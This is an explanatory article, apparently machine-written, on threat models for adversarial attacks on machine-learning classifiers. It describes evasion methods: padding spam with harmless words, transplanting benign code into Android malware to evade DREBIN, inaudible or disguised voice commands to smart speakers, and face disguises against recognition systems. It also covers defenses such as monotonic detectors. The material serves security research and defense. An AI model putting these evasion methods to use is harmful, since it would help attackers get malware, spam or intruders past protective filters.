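# Non-suspicious and content-constrained attackers on machine learning classifiers

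## Classifiers, attackers and what each is allowed to do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter sorts email into spam and not spam, a malware detector sorts programs in much the same way, and a photo-sharing site may use a classifier to mark uploads as allowed or prohibited. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples, and nearly all of them make mistakes. Anyone who gains from those mistakes has a reason to look for them. A content-constrained attacker may submit any input that still carries something useful, such as an advertisement or a working virus. A non-suspicious attacker may submit any input that would look real to a human. Both have far more freedom than the attacker in most academic research on the subject, who is given an input and may change it only very slightly.

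The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes between attacks on the training stage, when an algorithm builds the model from data, and attacks on the deployment stage, when the finished model labels new inputs. Planting bad examples in the training data is called poisoning. In evasion, which happens at deployment, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and finds an input that it labels wrongly. Spammers have long done this by misspelling words that give spam away or padding messages with words from ordinary mail. According to NIST, ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

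Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the score as $g(x)$, where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers. The classifier labels $x$ legitimate if the score is negative and malicious if it is positive. The attacker wants a malicious $x$ with a negative score, preferably far below zero, because a defender can catch inputs that score just below zero by lowering the cut-off slightly.

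An attacker can benefit from false positives, which are harmless inputs that the classifier labels as harmful, as well as from false negatives, such as a virus that gets through. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an unscrupulous merchant who gets a competitor's customers blocked as intruders.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of a real input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it that way. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers the wide sense. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) counts a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example because the photographer had looked for a setting that would fool the model.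 A leading vision model of the time tagged the photograph only as "material". Under this definition the attempt need not succeed, so it makes sense to ask what share of adversarial examples a model gets wrong. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, keeps the wide sense and calls an example "grounded" if the attacker built it from a harmless original. The wide sense also suits spam and malware better, because the people who write them often have no original to alter.

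### What a threat model has to state

Barreno and colleagues describe a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". Without one, nobody can check the claim that a classifier is secure, because every classifier with a nonzero error rate is insecure against some attacker. A threat model needs to state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker can and will submit (the action space), and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

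Attacks are usually divided by goal into targeted and untargeted. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a picture of a cat. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one chosen wrong label, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds if it returns any label other than "cat". *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks. The difference matters when a classifier controls a locked door, because the intruder must be mistaken for a person with access. When there are only two labels, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label.

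A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Many levels of access lie between these two. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access, and asks researchers to state whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm and whether queries return only a label or also the probabilities. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank some of these levels of access. For instance, they place seeing the scores above seeing only the label, because an attacker can work out the label from the scores but not the reverse.

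Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, find inputs that fool the substitute, and try them on the real target, where they often work. An attacker can also query the target directly, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The order of play may matter the most, though it gets the least attention. Barreno and colleagues describe the evasion game as a sequence of moves. The defender chooses a learning procedure, and then the attacker chooses a procedure for producing inputs. Training yields a classifier, the attacker's procedure generates inputs using whatever information it can access about that classifier, and the two sides add up the losses from the errors.

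If the first two moves are reversed and the attacker must commit first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and Goodfellow thinks the defender then usually wins. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites once used to keep out bots, are an example in which the websites were the attackers. They were trying to fool neural networks but had to publish their puzzles first, and networks have been able to read them since 2013.

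Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order of moves matters. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and learn. This defense doesn't work if the attack depends on the finished model, because the distribution is then no longer fixed. White-box studies therefore assume, often implicitly, that the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues think later attacks defeated several proposed detectors of adversarial examples partly because nobody had settled who moves first. Spam differs from both cases because both sides keep making moves for years.

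### The norm-bounded game

Most research has used one particular set of rules, and those rules did not start out as a model of any attacker. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know whether image classifiers are stable. A tiny change to a picture cannot turn a car into an ostrich, so it ought not to change the label. To test this they looked for the smallest change that does:

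$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $r$ is the change to it, $f$ is the classifier and $l$ is a wrong label the researchers picked. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. They could only solve the problem approximately, but for every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and altered the label. In one set of examples, a leading network of the time labelled all the altered images "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

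Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead fixed the size of the change in advance and asked how much damage it could do. Digital images often store each pixel at one of 256 levels and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. But small changes to many pixels can add up. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the sum toward a wrong answer, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, which is large when there are enough pixels, even if $\epsilon$ is small.

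This suggested an attack that needs very little compute. It changes each pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the error. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images of handwritten digits. After adversarial training, which includes attacked images with their correct labels in the training data, the error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%.

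The game that grew out of this work is now the standard one. In the form that Gilmer and colleagues give, the attacker looks for

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

- $x$ is the starting point, an input that comes at random from the data. The attacker does not choose it.
- $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds.
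- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label.
- $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change under some norm, meaning a mathematical measure of length. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel, and with $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance.
- $\epsilon$ is the budget. A common choice for photographs is 8/255 per pixel.
- "arg max" picks out the change, among all those within budget, that makes the loss as large as possible.

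The defender's half came with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\underset{\theta}{\text{minimize}} \;\; \text{the average over all } (x, y) \text{ of } \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)$$

The model has parameters $\theta$ and loss $L_\theta$. The defender chooses $\theta$ to keep the average loss over the data low, assuming that the attacker will do the worst thing permitted to every input. Adversarial training tries to solve this problem. Under their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Eight years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described the problem as "largely unsolved".

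People have given different reasons for limiting the norm, and these are easy to confuse. Many papers treat the limit as a stand-in for what a human would fail to notice. Goodfellow says it was never primarily about perception. Its purpose was to let a computer label test images without asking anyone, since an image close enough to a known cat is still a cat. On that view, $\epsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true label, and the setup is a "toy game" for basic research. Biggio and colleagues also limited distance, but they measured it from the attacker's own malicious file and used it to represent effort. For example, a spammer can change only so many words before the message stops making sense.

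The norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a photograph has been shifted sideways by one pixel, yet Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images this is a large change under any of the usual norms. Papers still use norms this way. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker posts doctored but harmless pictures online, other people use them in requests to an AI service, and the service's safety filter wrongly blocks the requests. The paper requires the doctoring to be imperceptible and enforces this with a bound on $\|\delta\|_\infty$. But the people who use those pictures have presumably never seen the clean originals, so the pictures would only need to look normal, which is a much looser requirement.

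### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues wanted rules that came from real attackers, and they described five action spaces.

| Action space | Starting point | What the submitted input must satisfy | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | No human can tell it from the starting point | A person comparing the two |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It keeps the content of the starting point | A person who recognises the content |
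| Non-suspicious input | None | It would look to a human like a real input | A person who sees only the input |
| Content-constrained input | None | It carries the payload | A person, or a test of whether it works |
| Unconstrained input | None | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose someone wants to post a particular intimate picture of a former partner on the photo-sharing site, whose classifier blocks such pictures. Under the tightest rule, this attacker may upload only a copy that nobody could tell from the original. Under the content-preserving rule, the attacker may crop the picture, tint it green or put a thick frame around it, as long as it still clearly shows the former partner.

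The content-constrained attacker on the same site is a troll who wants to post something objectionable and does not care what it is. The troll can try a thousand banned photographs, or stage a new one, and use whichever gets past the classifier.

A non-suspicious attacker can upload any image that looks like something an ordinary user would post, so it doesn't need to start with a banned photograph. For example, a saboteur might circulate holiday photos that the classifier mistakes for prohibited images, so that anyone who reposts them loses the post. An unconstrained attacker's uploads don't have to look ordinary. If the classifier flags coloured static, the attacker can upload static to clog up the moderators' queue.

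The goal changed along the way, and more or less had to. An attacker who wants a prohibited picture to pass as allowed must submit a prohibited picture, so the goal restricts the content of the input even where the rules about inputs don't.

Some of these sets lie inside others. A copy that nobody can tell from the original has kept its content, so the indistinguishable set is part of the content-preserving set. If the content to be kept includes the payload, the content-preserving set is part of the content-constrained set. All of them are part of the unconstrained set. An indistinguishable copy of a real photograph also looks like a real photograph, so it is in the non-suspicious set. The green picture in the thick frame is not in the non-suspicious set, because anyone can see that it has been tampered with.

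The non-suspicious and content-constrained sets partly overlap. The holiday snap is only in the non-suspicious set, because it looks normal but carries no payload. Covering a banned photograph in garish stripes preserves the payload but makes the image look abnormal, so it is only in the content-constrained set. A banned photograph that looks like an ordinary user's snapshot belongs to both sets if the observer is checking only for signs of tampering. An observer who is also looking for banned content would stop it, so the attacker would have to hide the payload from that person while keeping it visible to the intended audience.

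Real attackers can face both demands at once. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) deals with the actual files and programs an attacker can build (the problem space). It requires that an altered object still work and look plausible to an analyst.

The five spaces differ in two ways. One is whether the attacker has a starting point, without which a researcher cannot use a norm to measure how far the attacker has moved. Rando and colleagues describe the recent move to language models as a shift from constraints that depend on a given input to constraints that do not.

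Spam researchers had noticed the difference much earlier. The "shifty spammer" of Barreno and colleagues comes in two versions. One has a particular message to get past the filter. The other will settle for any spam that succeeds, and can alter several campaigns to see which of them get through, though so many trial messages may themselves attract notice. (Barreno and colleagues call the first version "Targeted", which has nothing to do with the choice of a wrong label.)

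An attacker's starting point can also make no practical difference. A person in disguise starts with their own face, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that this matters only if the defender saw the face before the disguise went on. Otherwise, the case is equivalent to one with no starting point.

The other question is whether a person or a function judges whether an input meets the attacker's constraints. Running altered malware can show whether it still works. No program can reliably determine whether a picture still shows the same person or whether a moderator would find it odd, so researchers use numerical measures of suspicion as approximations. Partly for this reason, Gilmer and colleagues thought non-suspicious and content-constrained attackers depended too much on their domains to be treated in general, and advised starting with concrete threats.

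### Whose side the observer is on

When a person judges the input, that person's goals matter a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues give one example for each of three roles.

People who watch a pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match are colluding with the attacker. They know the stream is illegal and will tolerate odd cropping, a big border or a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight. The attacker therefore has to get past the copyright classifier but does not need to be subtle.

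The people who come across the intimate photograph are neutral, meaning they neither help the attacker nor look for tampering. The attacker needs them to recognise the person in the picture, and visible editing does little to prevent that.

The third observer is a security guard. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from a building and want to get any one member inside. Cameras compare every face with a list of the banned, and guards patrol the entrances. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for strange behaviour. A disguise must therefore defeat the cameras and also look like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the same attackers would be unconstrained, even with the same cameras and software in place.

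Fenaux and Kerschbaum have tried to cover all five spaces with one definition. They model the observer as a "distinguisher", a function with roughly human abilities that outputs 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for a harmless one. This describes the guard well enough, but it fits the boxing audience poorly, because they can see that somebody has doctored the picture and are still willing to watch.

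## Attackers who must deliver particular content

A spammer sends email in order to sell something, so a message that gets past the filter but advertises nothing is worthless. Let $\text{payload}(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ carries the content the attacker needs, and 0 if it does not. If $f$ is the classifier, the content-constrained attacker wants

$$\text{any } x \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{payload}(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = \text{benign}$$

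Unlike the norm-bounded game, this problem has no original input and no budget $\epsilon$. It can still cover the content-preserving attacker if the payload test refers to a particular original. For example, for someone pirating a boxing match, $\text{payload}(x) = 1$ only if $x$ still shows that match.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so there will usually be an input that delivers the required content and is misclassified. The more useful question is how hard it is to find. Suppose a filter catches 99% of spam and a spammer writes 300 messages from scratch. If the filter's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one message getting through would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. They won't be fully independent, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other, but the spammer can also see which messages got through and write more like them.

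Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. These defenders use the detectors where few attackers have much reason to try, for example against known malware families used by unsophisticated criminals.

### Who or what checks the payload

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, and running altered malware shows whether it still works only in the cases tested. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* therefore counts an altered program as equivalent to the original if both give the same results on a chosen set of tests.

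An advertisement only works if a person understands it, but this requirement is hard to express in a formula. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, show what can go wrong when a model of a spammer omits it. They trained a simple classifier to tell a genuine order confirmation from a fake warning about a compromised account. Rewording the warning to say that the account was "in danger" was enough to evade the classifier, but a string of random letters worked even better. The attacker's loss, where lower is better for the attacker, was 0.869 for the reworded warning and 0.443 for the random letters. A simulated spammer that optimises only for evasion will therefore choose gibberish, and a defender who trains against it will be preparing for messages that nobody would send.

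The proposed remedy is to require the simulated spammer's text to stay close to a real spam message. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures the texts' similarity, with a maximum of 1. The reworded warning scored 0.992 against the original and the gibberish scored 0.735, so a minimum score of 0.9, for example, would rule out the gibberish. Classifiers trained against this restricted spammer did better on average than those trained with the existing approach.

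This fix is reasonable, but it differs from the constraint in the formula. It assumes the spammer has a starting point and a particular meaning to preserve, and a spammer willing to advertise something else needs neither.

### Spam, trolls and pirated boxing

The scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues describe differ in what has to survive and in whether the attacker begins with a particular input.

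| Scenario | What must survive | Who or what judges it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | An advertisement | The recipient | None |
| Image spam | An advertisement inside a picture | The recipient | None |
| Malware | The malicious function | The victim's computer | None |
| Content troll | Something objectionable | Other users of the site | None |
| Pirated pay-per-view stream | The match | Viewers who want to watch it | The broadcast |
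| Harassing image | A recognisable person | Anyone who comes across it | The picture |

Gilmer and colleagues offer these examples as sketches and do not claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems involved, but several describe things that people were already doing. Image spammers put their advertisement in a picture attached to the email and design the whole picture to avoid detection, so it looks nothing like an ordinary photograph with a little noise added. Malware authors write polymorphic viruses, which encrypt the payload and randomise the decryption routine so that copies with the same function look different. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such people would limit themselves to small changes in whatever features the defender measures.

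Besides cropping and re-filming, pirates have hidden films inside 360-degree videos. Pirates start from an original broadcast, and the defender can compare each upload with it. This makes the defender's job easier than it is with the troll, where there is no original. However, a live match loses most of its value when it ends, so the pirate needs to evade the classifier for only a couple of hours.

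Even the rules are harder to define in the troll's case. Gilmer and colleagues list some details a researcher would have to settle, such as what counts as the same visual content, how the game repeats, and when human users flag a post.

### From a list of numbers to a working program

An attack on an image classifier can alter the pixels directly, and the result is still an image. A software classifier, however, works on a list of numbers computed from the program rather than the program itself. These lists make up the feature space, and real programs make up the problem space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each program $z$ to its list $x = \varphi(z)$.

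DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, is a typical example. Each of its many features is a one or a zero that records whether an app contains a particular permission, web address or other component. An algorithm can easily work out which features to flip to make DREBIN label a malicious app as harmless. The attacker then needs an actual app with those feature values, but $\varphi$ has no inverse, because many different apps can share the same values and some combinations of values match no app.

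*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* sets out four things that anyone designing such an attack has to specify:

- The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still passes the tests of its function.
- Plausibility means that it looks real to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to establish.
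- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive whatever cleaning happens before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

The attacker then looks for a sequence of transformations $T$ that makes the altered program $T(z)$ look as harmless as possible to the classifier while meeting all four conditions. In feature space the result is

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

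Here $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is a set of side effects. For instance, to add one harmless-looking function call, the attacker may also have to supply valid parameters and import the code the call depends on, and these additions can also change features. The side effects can raise or lower the score. In software, the attacker generally can't calculate them exactly in advance, so finding a working attack takes some trial and error.

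The paper proves that an attack on the real object is possible only if an attack exists in feature space under the equivalent constraints. It also proves that a real attack is certain to be possible if, in addition, the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, with no side effects. Images nearly meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software usually doesn't meet it. A defender can therefore protect real programs by ruling out every permitted attack in feature space, but researchers who find such an attack still have to show that someone could build it.

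The same paper builds one by cutting working pieces of code out of harmless Android apps and transplanting them into malicious ones. The attack removes nothing from the malicious app, so the payload stays intact. In experiments on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it produced thousands of apps that evaded DREBIN or a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes each on average. The hardened version spreads its weight more evenly over the features so that an attacker has to change more of them. An earlier attack by other researchers only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. A defender could undo some of those changes by checking for permissions that the code never uses.

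Each of these attacks starts with an existing piece of malware, $z$. This is convenient for researchers and probably for many criminals, who have old code to reuse. But a malware author can also write a new program, so these are only some of the possible attacks.

### Whether the rules of a domain protect it

Many changes to the features correspond to nothing real, so the rules of the domain might themselves provide some defence. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) tested this on records of network traffic and on data about phishing websites. For example, TCP and UDP are two ways of sending data over a network, and a record of UDP traffic cannot contain TCP flags. If an attack produces a UDP record with those flags, a defender can discard it as impossible.

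The researchers had an algorithm learn the rules from data. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and removes each one that a real training example breaks. Fewer than 2% of the real examples held back for testing broke the remaining rules, but up to 82% of the outputs from a standard gradient-based attack did.

The researchers then used a solver to repair the invalid examples by changing a few more features. Many of the repaired examples no longer fooled the model. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

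This probably overstates the protection. The experiment counted an example as correctly classified if the solver could not repair it, which was the case for about 40% of the phishing examples from the standard attack. The models also used only 10 or 11 features, which leaves few ways around a rule, and the standard attack ignored the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes one influential feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the solver could repair almost all of the new attack's invalid outputs.

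The researchers also had to approximate the requirement that an attack still work, because they could not turn a row of numbers back into network traffic and replay it. They kept each feature within the range already seen for its class. An attack meant to flood a server, for instance, had to keep a high packet rate. Some of the examples that passed this check might not have done any damage, because features that are each in range do not always combine into a working attack.

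*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) builds the domain's rules into the attack from the start. The method changes the feature with the most influence on the classifier's output, then updates every feature that depends on it so that totals, averages and ratios stay consistent. In one case, adding 12 network connections changed a label from malicious to benign, and someone who controls an infected computer can easily open 12 more. A domain's rules prevent many careless attacks, but an attacker who knows the rules can often work within them.

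### What it costs to get through

Spam researchers described the attacker's limits more directly, by assigning a penalty to each change to a message. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, who makes changes only if getting through is worth more than the total penalty. The filter's designer works out this response in advance and chooses the filter accordingly. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped that assumption and asked how many test messages a spammer would need to send to find one that passes with a low penalty.

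If $c(x)$ is the cost of producing and sending $x$, and $V$ is what a delivered payload is worth, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\text{minimize } c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{payload}(x) = 1, \quad f(x) = \text{benign}$$

and the attack is worthwhile if the lowest cost is below $V$. A classifier with known holes can still be useful under this model if they are expensive enough to exploit.

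A hypothetical spam filter shows how this differs from a norm bound. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores 5 or more. The advertisement's words add 7 to the score, and each harmless word the spammer adds subtracts 1. The spammer must add three harmless words to get the message through, because two would only lower the score to 5.

A researcher could correctly prove that no spammer who adds at most two words can get this message past the filter. The proof would not protect anybody, because a spammer can add a third word with almost no effort. If the designer cuts the credit for a harmless word from 1 to 0.01, the spammer needs 201 of them, which is about one paragraph pasted from a novel at the bottom of the message. A limit on the number of changes makes sense only if something about the attacker's situation explains it. Gilmer and colleagues accept such a limit in one earlier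 study of spam because that study justified it realistically.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that Lowd and Meek demonstrated this kind of attack on spam filters more than twenty years ago, using "good words" typical of legitimate email. Many malware detectors still have the same weakness. Other researchers inserted extra content into malicious PDF files and lowered one detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

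### Classifiers that additions cannot fool

The invented filter would have no such problem if harmless words earned no credit at all. The advertisement would then score 7 whatever the spammer added. A classifier with this property is called monotonic. If $x \le x'$ means that every feature of $x'$ is at least as large as the same feature of $x$, and $f = 1$ means malicious, the condition is

$$x \le x' \;\text{ implies }\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

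An attacker who can only increase features cannot change a malicious label to a benign one. This guarantee does not depend on a perturbation bound $\epsilon$, so it holds however many words the attacker adds.

The drawback is that the monotonic filter can't use harmless words as evidence that a message is legitimate. A pharmacist's newsletter might contain the same drug names as the advertisement, surrounded by a page of ordinary medical prose. The original filter would let the newsletter through because of that prose, but the monotonic version would block it.

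In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues applied the idea to Windows malware. They worked out which features of an existing detector a malware author could easily change, and in which direction. For instance, importing an extra library function is trivial, but removing one that the malware uses means finding another way to do the same job. They kept features that are hard to change or easy to change in only one direction. They dropped those that are easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, which an author can change by using a proxy.

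Incer and colleagues first had to redefine some features. A digital signature from a trusted company is evidence that a program is harmless, and it is easy to remove but very hard to obtain. They therefore set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing, so that the only easy change increases it. The original detector also had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, and an attacker could turn one of these features off by switching packers. They replaced them with a single feature for whether the program uses any packer. They kept 8 of 13 categories and about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

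For each of five dates, they trained on scans from before the date and tested on the scans right after it. The monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary classifier that used all the features detected 74.6%, with false alarms on 0.9%. They call the gap of about 13 percentage points "the cost of security". The two classifiers differ in their features as well as in monotonicity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

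When nobody is attacking, the defender can avoid much of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program when either one does. One such combination detected 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56 of those percentage points, which an attacker could not reduce with any of the easy changes. The other 17 depended on the ordinary classifier, so they were open to evasion.

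Neural networks can be monotonic too. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a network that has no negative weights, so no feature can lower the score, and then relaxes the restriction to recover some accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of what a program does while it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so the program can't lower it by doing a lot of innocent things afterwards.

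*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows more generally that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be expressed as a monotonic one. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding features that still separate malware from harmless programs after the attacker has made every easy change.

### The price in 2026

The most extensive comparison so far is the one by Herzog and colleagues. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Their simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each piece of malware. The strongest attacker knew the whole model and, at each step, added the piece that lowered the score the most. It succeeded against at least 95% of the malware that each ordinary detector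 had caught, with one exception at 64%. None of the attacks ever evaded a monotonic detector. (The experiment used precomputed effects of each piece of code on the features, so the attacked apps did not all exist as working programs.)

The paper that introduces the MalSets detector traces the weakness to addition inside the models. Many detectors begin by summing a contribution from every feature, so enough harmless features can cancel out the malicious ones. For each of 200 internal quantities, MalSets takes the largest value that any feature contributes. Adding features can only raise these maximums or leave them unchanged, and a final layer with no negative weights makes the whole score monotonic.

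The evaluation used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls with both missed malware and false alarms. Without any attack, MalSets scored 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the monotonic final layer, a loss of about a fifth. Older monotonic designs lost more, including one based on the work of Incer and colleagues (37%) and a simple neural network (65%). Still, MalSets beat ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison even without an attack.

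Monotonic detectors lose accuracy partly because of the limited set of features they use. Suppose a harmless app has every feature that a piece of malware has, plus some others. A monotonic detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. With the usual list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malware had a harmless counterpart like this. MalSets uses the text of every feature, including features that first appeared after training, which reduced the share to 3%.

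Ordinary detectors also do better if the defender keeps learning from the attacks. In another experiment, the monthly updates included malware modified to evade detection, and a simulated analyst labelled the 400 apps whose classifications were least certain. The version of MalSets without the monotonic layer then reached an F1 score of 36.7%, not far below the monotonic version's 38.4%, although about a quarter of the malware it would have caught still evaded detection. This recovery depended on the attacker stopping as soon as an app passed as harmless. When the attacker kept adding code until the classification was too certain for the app to be sent to the analyst, the score fell to 30.3%. The monotonic version scored 38.4% in both cases.

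To evade a monotonic detector, an attacker has to remove malicious features rather than add harmless ones. Microsoft, which has seen attackers routinely stuff malware with harmless features, makes the same point. How hard removal is depends on the payload. Ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, and Incer and colleagues see no easy way for its author to avoid that, but they think the author could probably find a substitute for an imported library function with some work. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove or disguise features, though they acknowledge that both are feasible. They describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Monotonicity also does not protect against poisoning of the training data.

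Spam gives the defender less fixed content to rely on, because most words have substitutes. Benfield and colleagues got a fake account warning through by replacing words, and a monotonic filter offers no guarantee against that. If "compromised" raises the score and "in danger" does not, the spammer can use "in danger" instead, and the reader will still understand the message.

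## Attackers who must look ordinary to people

A reader can understand a message perfectly well and still think there is something wrong with it. That matters little to a spammer who only needs a few buyers. It matters a great deal to a non-suspicious attacker, because a person who notices something odd may step in. Let $s(x)$ be the share of people who, shown the input $x$ on its own, suspect that someone has tampered with it. The attacker wants

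$$\text{any } x \quad \text{such that} \quad s(x) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = \text{the label the attacker wants}$$

where $\tau$ is the most suspicion the attacker can afford.

This formula contains no original input, unlike a rule that requires an indistinguishable copy. The observer has only a general idea of what such inputs look like, and $x$ can be as far from any particular real input as the attacker likes.

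An altered text can look ordinary without being indistinguishable from the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different passages are never indistinguishable, since anyone who has both can find the changed word. Building on the categories of Gilmer and colleagues, the paper makes non-suspicion a separate constraint from preserving meaning or grammar. Its example is "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which means the same as Shakespeare's line but mixes modern slang with early modern English. A reader who knows the sonnet will spot the change at once, even without the original at hand. Suspicion also depends on context, because a sentence that fits a kindergartner's homework can look odd in an academic paper.

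### Voice assistants and guarded doors

Gilmer and colleagues offer two scenarios for this attacker. In the first, the attacker wants to make a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo, unlock a security system or buy something. The attacker can get sound into the home through a voicemail or a television advertisement, but the device must recognize a command in that sound without people in the room noticing anything unusual.

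Gilmer and colleagues admit that the scenario only works if someone is in the room listening and the device acts without confirming the command aloud. If the device announces that it is unlocking the door, the listener will hear that, however innocent the advertisement sounded. An attacker who doesn't mind the announcement presumably doesn't mind if the command sounds strange either. If nobody is at home, the attacker is unconstrained and can play any sound.

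Researchers had already produced two kinds of sound for such attacks. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made noises that people could not understand but that devices took as commands. Later work altered clean recordings so slightly that the result was 99% similar to the original. Gilmer and colleagues argue that how much less suspicious the second kind is depends on where the device is. Garbled noise might alarm someone in a quiet living room but draw no attention in a workshop. The near-copy does have the advantage of sounding like ordinary audio. But nobody in the room has the clean recording, so being close to it doesn't in itself help the attacker, who could equally well compose a new jingle.

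In the second scenario, a banned group has to get one member past both face-recognition cameras and guards. A balaclava would hide the face from the software but alert the guards, so the group needs something like make-up or a prosthetic that looks like a real face and doesn't match anyone on the banned list. Without guards, the group could use a balaclava, unless the software raises an alarm when it detects a covered face.

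Giving the guards more information also changes the problem. Suppose the door opens only for people on an approved list, so the attacker has to impersonate one of them. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition in this setting with specially designed glasses. Gilmer and colleagues think a real intruder would prefer a high-quality disguise that also fools the guard, who may have instructions to compare the visitor with the photograph the system has matched. If the guard makes that comparison, the intruder has to look like the person in the photograph, but otherwise only has to look ordinary.

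### Putting a number on suspicion

Morris and colleagues propose estimating $s(x)$ directly by showing judges a shuffled mix of real and attacked texts and asking whether each is real or computer-altered. An attacked text is non-suspicious if the share of judges who call it altered is at most a threshold $\tau$, whose value they leave open.

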